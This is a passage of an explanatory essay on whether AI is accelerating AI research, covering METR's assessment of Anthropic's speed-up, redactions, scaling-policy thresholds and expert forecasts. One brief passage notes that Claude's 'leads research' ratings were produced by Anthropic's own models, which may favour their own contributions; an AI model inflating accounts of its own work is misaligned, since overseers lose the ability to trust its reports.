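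The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The shortage of computing power would matter less and less if AI became steadily better than people at predicting from a small model how a large one would behave, but it would remain if AI were only as good as people at this.

Forethought suggests that better algorithms could also get around the shortage by reducing the computing each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also let a company train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. If researchers have to test their ideas at the scale of the best model, the number of tests they can run does not change. Forethought's suggestion works only if researchers can learn enough from models that are well behind the best.

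Training the final model may also need more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. A company with a fixed amount of computing power might therefore discover better methods but be unable to benefit from them until it had more chips.

All of this assumes that computing power stays fixed while AI systems do the research. That is reasonable for an explosion lasting a few months, but not for one lasting several years, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and companies can spend what they earn from better models on more chips. This hardware loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop could not do so alone, but it would be slower, and it depends on investors, power stations and local politics. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American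 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

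## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate how much AI helps researchers partly from what Anthropic's engineers say about themselves, because companies keep most of the better evidence private. Anthropic later let staff of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, examine some of that evidence while working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

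METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also thought AI caused most of the speed-up.

Most of the staff who worked on the project came to believe in the doubling, despite having reasons to expect otherwise. METR explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in something else. Some members of the team still disagreed at the end.

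### What Anthropic showed METR

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces much of METR's account of its access to information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing used in each kind of training, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, staff numbers, and its own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR also held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

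METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

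That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't cover every choice METR could have made in analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. It offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

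The result can also depend on a few models. Anthropic had earlier fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. But the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the line. From these models alone, a reader could conclude that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

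Mowshowitz concedes that this was a valid reading of the public models but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

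### What the index leaves out

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Deciding which research question is worth a year of work is messy in this sense. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace on the index without doubling its progress towards Bostrom's superintelligence.

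The comparison also depends on the earlier period, and METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If it was, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. The line would also steepen without any speedup in research if recent points on the index were easier to gain than earlier ones.

METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to rise further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

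### Why METR thinks AI is responsible

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Computing power is the obvious alternative explanation because Anthropic trains its models with much more of it every year. But the amount was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it could explain a change in the pace of progress only if its growth had sped up.

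This doesn't rule out other causes, such as more computing for experiments (which is separate from training compute), better hires, or a good method discovered by luck. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI contributed more over time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though METR considered this number very uncertain.

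The 80 percent is a share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not of all its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2. AI's help would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2).

### What the staff say

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

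METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers. Also, an employee who finishes tasks 12 times faster doesn't make the company 12 times faster, because the work may still have to wait for a training run or a colleague's decision.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used the survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so weak survey evidence can mislead in either direction.

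Some of the doubt comes from people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were as useful as the company's earlier fourfold figure would imply if taken literally. On that reading, Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

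### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and found a gain for researchers of more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed, and he notes that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

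The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher does, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. If half of that code is padding, or fixes for mistakes in the rest, research output only doubles. Engineers who write code with AI have little reason to keep it short, so the assumption could easily be wrong.

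### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive for AI to double Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

She starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on the product of two things, the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Researchers improve only the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, better methods would have to contribute three units, triple what they did before. If methods had contributed two thirds of the growth to begin with, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

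Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product, tripling output with no extra experiments requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the earlier steps and gets a range of about four to nine.

She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace. She thinks that after several months the required gain may be about tenfold, which she compares to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

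Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's own estimate of 12. But her result depends heavily on how much Anthropic's progress is assumed to have sped up. If training compute and methods used to contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.3 times instead of 2 would require labour to be only about 2.6 times as productive, while a speed-up of 3 times would require it to be 25 times as productive. METR considered all these speed-ups plausible, so a wide range of survey answers would have appeared to fit.

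Her calculation is more useful as evidence of how much experiments limit research. In one case Whitfill and Wu consider, researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, and no amount of extra labour could more than double the speed of research. In that case, AI labour alone could not have made better methods arrive 2.5 or 3 times as fast. If METR is right about both the doubling and its main cause, experiments must limit research at Anthropic less than this case assumes, or the company must have sharply increased the computing power available for them, or AI must have made each experiment more informative.

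METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it against the economists' estimates.

### The missing evidence

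In exchange for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

The public case rests mainly on AECI, while METR's own belief also rests on a lot of unpublished evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That is a natural reading, but METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

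Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

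His concern about a roadmap is reasonable, since METR would worry more if every company doubled its pace than if only one did. But acting on it leaves outsiders unable to test the most important claim, that AI caused the increase. The 1.9 figure could be correct even if something else was the cause.

An episode from August shows why outside access was useful even on these terms. Anthropic had published a risk report acknowledging a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and judged that the public report "overall understates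 the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The difference between just under two and just over two would hardly matter if Anthropic had not made two a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when:

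- overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research; and
- the automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

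Whether the threshold has been met depends largely on the words "fastest sustained rate". METR compared recent progress with an average over a period that may have been slow. If Anthropic had once kept up a faster pace without much help from AI, doubling the average would not meet the threshold. The second condition is easier to satisfy, because AI only has to be a plausible cause, and METR thinks it is the main one. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to the policy.

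### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In April, before any of METR's findings, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration across the whole field. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, to each of four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. This is a better test than seeing which curve passes closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can fit random variation and still predict badly.

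Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The result is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because people developed the training method, and a single good method can raise the pace for a while even if AI did none of the research. Reasoning models also arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so they can't by themselves explain why Anthropic sped up again afterwards.

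The scores on Epoch's public index are consistent with either account. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's models gained about 24 points, or 10 a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, 13 months later, they gained 17, or nearly 16 a year. Two intervals can't show when the pace increased, and some of the increase could have happened in 2024.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) responded to the enthusiasts using OpenAI's data on how its models perform on real research tasks. He read the results as flat. This is a serious reason for doubt, because these tasks are closer to researchers' daily work than mathematics competitions are. It is also compatible with METR's finding. If a model does the programming quickly and a person does the rest, research can speed up a good deal while the model's record on complete tasks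 hardly changes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found something like this division of labour. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' own authors rejected both sets of results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

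Two papers are a small sample, and the models were weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October. But the failure is informative, because engineering is the well-specified part of research. The agents could not produce work that an expert in the subject would accept. Until models can, a company needs people to direct the work and throw away bad results, and their limited time restricts how fast everything else can go.

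On 20 November METR published a separate evaluation of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Using public models avoids the problem of Anthropic's redactions, but abilities are only indirect evidence of how much a company's research has sped up.

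### Helping and leading

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the term. In weak recursion, people use AI to build better AI but still decide what to work on. In strong recursion, AI systems design and build their successors without human involvement. The Indian Express defines the term as strong recursion, while Genewein and colleagues would count an AI system that merely selects training data for the next one.

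METR's evidence is about weak recursion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions would play a larger role soon. McCandlish likewise understood METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

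AI companies have their own measures of how much their models lead research rather than help with it. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A model may misjudge which contributions mattered and may favour its own.

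In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and by OpenAI's figures, they had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can save researchers a lot of time, but it can't run a research program on its own. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

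Weak recursion may still matter. Chalmers's and Good's arguments begin with a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, but the growth equations depend only on how much faster research goes. They give the same result whether people with AI assistants double the pace or AI systems do it on their own. The difference comes later, because assistance can speed up research only so much while people remain a necessary part of every project.

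### Why a doubled pace settles so little

On an index like AECI, a steady gain in points corresponds to roughly exponential growth in the computing and efficiency behind the models. If the yearly gain doubles, that exponential growth is faster. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a single comparison between two periods can't show whether it will.

Here are three possible futures, with invented numbers. The pace before the speed-up is 1:

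| | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary spurt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A permanent step up | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A speed-up that compounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Someone who measures progress at the end of the second year gets the same answer in all three cases. Anthropic in October 2026 is roughly in that position. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of progress in months or less. Anthropic's doubling is well short of that, since two years of progress still took one year. But any gradual runaway would pass through a doubling, so the modest speed-up doesn't rule one out.

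El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that self-improvement had produced only modest gains that soon levelled off. That doesn't fit well with the finding that AI helped Anthropic do two years' work in one. The finding also counts against the idea that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless in AI research. Both points depend on METR being right about the cause.

It is weaker evidence against Thorstad, who denies that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He could accept everything METR found and still expect the pace to level off. To test his view, researchers need to track how the pace changes. Cotra's point about easy ideas running out implies that Anthropic's progress should start to slow if AI's help stops growing while computing and hiring grow as before.

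## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

AI companies keep much of the best evidence about their progress private, so outsiders may reasonably ask what experts expect. Researchers have polled specialists about human-level AI since the 1970s. The polls are better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of what will happen, since small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers by decades. Only a few polls have covered superintelligence.

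### The main surveys

In 1973, the AI pioneer Donald Michie published one of the first polls, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build computers as intelligent as an adult human. The largest group, a quarter of them, chose more than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe that poll and several later ones before reporting their own. In 2012 and 2013 they approached about 550 people and got 170 responses. The respondents had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or one on AGI, belonged to the Greek AI association, or were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. People from the AGI conferences, who were unusually committed to building AGI, gave 72 of the responses.

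Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Among the most-cited authors, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050.

The research group AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers, with questions nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The latest round came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and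 about 10 percent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

AI Impacts sets a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom did, since its machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. These are the dates by which respondents thought that 50 percent likely:

| Year of survey | Date for 50 percent | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
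| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In eight years, the event that researchers were forecasting came 27 years closer. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever one asks, but if these researchers had simply kept postponing the event, it would have stayed about equally far away. The biggest change was between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Respondents may have overreacted to ChatGPT or been too cautious before.

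Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts derive these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, so no respondent necessarily gave any of the dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 2022 result as 2060 instead of 2059, so differences of a year or two mean little.

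The samples may also be biased. Researchers optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in it or to answer surveys about it. But the samples probably underrepresent staff of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. This could affect the results considerably. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but many also own shares whose value depends on optimism about AI.

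### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the date for a 50 percent chance of this was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task.

The gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps people think of separate, well-defined pieces of work when they read "every task" and of jobs such as nurse or judge when they read "every occupation".

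A journalist writing in 2026 could use the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to match people either in 16 years or in 72. Averaging the two figures wouldn't help, because the respondents evidently had no settled date in mind. The surveys are more useful for tracking how answers to the same question change over time.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, instead surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel expected AI to have sizeable effects on society by 2040, and that its median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". Someone could accept that forecast without expecting AGI by 2040.

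The panel also forecasts what its own members will say, which is easy to mistake for a forecast about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out the mistake, and *Introducing LEAP* now correctly says that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert could be almost certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

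### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Unusually, Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence might follow high-level machine intelligence. They told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence existed, and asked how likely machines were to "greatly surpass" every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within 30 years.

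For the longer period, the median was 90 percent among people from the AGI conferences but 50 percent among the most-cited authors. A respondent who gave the most-cited authors' median answers to both questions would see a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2050 and a 50 percent chance of superhuman ones within 30 years of their arrival. Together, those answers imply only that the chance of superhuman machines by 2080 is at least one in four.

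AI Impacts has asked researchers about an argument closer to Good's idea, that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, about half of respondents gave the argument roughly even or better odds of being broadly correct. The argument is conditional, so a researcher who expects no human-level AI this century could still agree with it.

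For a 2025 panel report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, asked about methods instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those respondents could still expect AGI soon if they thought a better approach was about to be found. The question is also hard to apply to later systems, because developers have changed their training methods as well as increasing the scale.

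In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers in one of the few recent surveys about superintelligence. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 6 percent, or about six people, thought superintelligence already existed, 21 percent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25. On AGI, 22 percent said it already existed, while 52 percent said it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is better evidence that researchers disagree about what "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean than it is evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

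### The forecasts of November 2026

After METR's report on Anthropic, some prominent forecasters gave much earlier dates than any of these surveys. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

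They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in models' "research taste", meaning their judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The runs of their earlier computer model that matched METR's findings gave a median of February 2027. These methods draw heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

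In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings implied. If the measurement is right, a surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would have required a much smaller revision. Lifland and colleagues also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

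Their dates had moved before, in both directions:

- In April 2025 *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion that passed the human level in mid-2027 and reached superintelligence by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".
- That December, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had.
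- By early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but it would be unwise to make plans that assume the November dates are unlikely to move again.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers continued on their current path and did not slow down. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports one of his reasons, which is that he believes AI produced more advances in mathematics that October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the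 same way, though he concedes that it is messier and depends more on computing power.

Other people who take an intelligence explosion seriously were more cautious. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

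Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarming forecasts are still outliers, even among people who worry about AI risk. The forecasters also belong to a small community (Cotra and Christiano, for instance, are married), and many of them were responding to the same report, so their agreement does not provide several independent reasons to believe the forecasts.

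OpenAI published its findings later in November, with more data than Anthropic had allowed METR to release. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October, the length of real work OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's time horizons predict. Progress may really have sped up more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but if two leading companies differ this much, forecasters should hesitate to predict the whole field's progress mainly from one of them.

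### How the enthusiasts' dates fared

The best-known early dates were wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What would happen | Date | State at the end of 2026 |
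|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Did not happen |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Herbert Simon was often right about what computers would do but wrong about when. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later, and computer proofs of important new theorems took longer still. A badly missed date therefore doesn't refute an argument that machines will eventually do something, although repeated misses are a reason to trust a forecaster's next date less.

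Vinge and Kurzweil have done better so far, partly because their deadlines are later. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is 32 years earlier than the median in AI Impacts' first survey, conducted in 2016. If machines reach the human level before 2045, his date will have been closer than the median. He would deserve credit for that, but it wouldn't show that his reasons were right. He expected scientists to learn the software of intelligence by studying the brain, but developers built today's language models by training them on text.

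Kokotajlo has one of the stronger records. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he described the next five years of AI in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judges that he got most of it right up to early 2025. His errors included expecting American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and predicting a rise in AI propaganda that did not occur. Alexander was not impartial, since he had worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, and he said he did not expect the group to be as lucky again.

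### How the sceptics' forecasts fared

Sceptics have mostly been wrong about what machines would soon be able to do. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. A reader who took the title to mean that progress was about to level off would have been badly misled, though Marcus can reply that he was writing about reliability and understanding, and that models still make silly mistakes. LeCun's claim about what a "GPT-5000" would never learn also proved wrong.

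People with no particular reason to be sceptical also underestimated progress. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of difficult high-school competition problems, by the following June. They predicted about 13 percent, but the result was about 50 percent. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up AI development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's figures, if correct, imply a speedup of about 1.7 times at Anthropic.

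Sceptics about the larger claims have a much better record. Since 1965, anyone who predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within five years has been right whenever the five years have passed. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants estimated when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen, and neither group has been proved wrong.

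### What a track record can show

These records concern different kinds of prediction, so one does not offset the other. Enthusiasts predicted very general abilities too early, while sceptics and cautious panels underestimated scores on particular tests. Enthusiasts could now be right about tests and sceptics about general abilities, in which case models would keep exceeding expectations on tests but take decades longer to do everything a person can do.

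A long run of correct "not yet" predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who predicts every minute that a kettle won't boil in the next minute will be right until the last minute before it boils. Measuring the water's temperature is a better way to tell how close it is to boiling. The equivalent for superintelligence is to look at what machines can do and how fast they are improving, although nobody knows how capable they would need to be.

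Nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, since there has never been one. Success at predicting benchmark scores or chip exports is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't test a forecaster's assumptions about the returns to research once machines do most of it. Those assumptions may be the main source of disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests on opposite sides of whether AI threatens human existence disagreed mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts.

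Even a clear result will settle less than people may expect about whose forecasts to trust. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. Suppose someone trusts them equally and, for simplicity, takes Kokotajlo's figure as 50. If no explosion happens, trust in Erdil should rise from 50 percent to about 62 percent (80 ÷ 130), because Erdil gave that outcome 80 percent and Kokotajlo gave it 50. If one does happen, trust in Kokotajlo should rise to about 71 percent (50 ÷ 70).

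For 2027, Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are easier to check because people can time a robot folding laundry but will argue about whether a machine is superintelligent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues assumed that nobody would slow AI development, so their forecast won't get a fair test if companies or governments do so before then.
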